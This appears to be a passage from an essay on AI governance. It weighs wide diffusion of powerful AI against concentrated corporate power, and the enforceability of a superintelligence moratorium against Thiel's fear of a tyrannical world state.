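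Cannon's alternative is to spread powerful AI widely, but this brings back the danger behind his own Compassion Argument, that one person with a terrible weapon could kill everybody. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Two years earlier it had sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building and hurt nobody, because it used a harmless vaccine strain. A well-informed adviser might have pointed out the mistake. Cannon expects that people with similar power will have to cooperate, but a balance of power does not deter people who want to bring on the end of the world, as members of Aum did.

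He could answer that defenders would have powerful AI too. That answer may hold for computer security, where a defender can repair a program in hours. It is less reassuring for disease, because people need time to make and distribute a vaccine even if an AI designs it in a day.

Unrestricted development also concentrates power. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025) argues that the few people who will control systems close to human-level general intelligence are a danger that deserves as much attention as misaligned machines. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders who describe superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. These leaders ask for the kind of trust that Cannon tells people to refuse. The Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit Gong (2026) shares the concern, saying in *AI is not value–neutral*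 that a broad human conversation should shape the moral compass of AI systems and that a few people should not dictate it.

A defender of rapid development may hope that one responsible company will win the race and then share its power. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post written after a discussion with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, doubts that people can reach "a decentralized future via centralized means" and compares the attempt to revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. In his lectures, Thiel warned about a government that gains total power by promising safety. A company could gain the same power by promising cures, and Christians who fear the beast of Revelation have as much reason to fear that power in a company as in a government.

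### Whether a pause escapes the objection

A conditional moratorium would need many of the same inspectors as a permanent ban, because a secret project would be just as dangerous in the second year of a five-year pause as in the second year of a permanent ban. If inspections alone lead to tyranny, a moratorium is no safer than a ban.

How intrusive a ban must be, however, depends on how long it lasts. Companies now train the most capable systems with huge numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could monitor these factories and data centres without entering anyone's home. As chips and training methods improve, companies will be able to train such systems in smaller buildings, and the enforcers of a permanent ban might eventually have to search offices and bedrooms. The longer a ban lasts, the closer it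 comes to the world state that Thiel describes, though a moratorium might end before reaching that point.

Thiel can reply that temporary powers tend to last. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months in an emergency, and for centuries they gave up the office on time. Then Sulla took it without a time limit, and Julius Caesar later took it for life. The conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence* create a similar risk, because scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe, and whoever decides whether they have agreed will be powerful. Governments could reduce this risk by letting a moratorium lapse every few years unless they voted to renew it. But it might then lapse while superintelligence was still dangerous, so a person's view of the rule will depend on whether they fear superintelligence more than they fear the inspectors enforcing the moratorium.

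Cannon's principles leave room for such a moratorium. He rejects *indiscriminate* deceleration, and a pause that covered only systems capable of dominating everyone else would be selective, as his gods are. If voters in many countries chose the pause, no vanguard would be imposing it on them. His sense of urgency gives him a stronger objection if a major power refused to join. The countries that paused would fall behind that power and might help create the singleton he fears.
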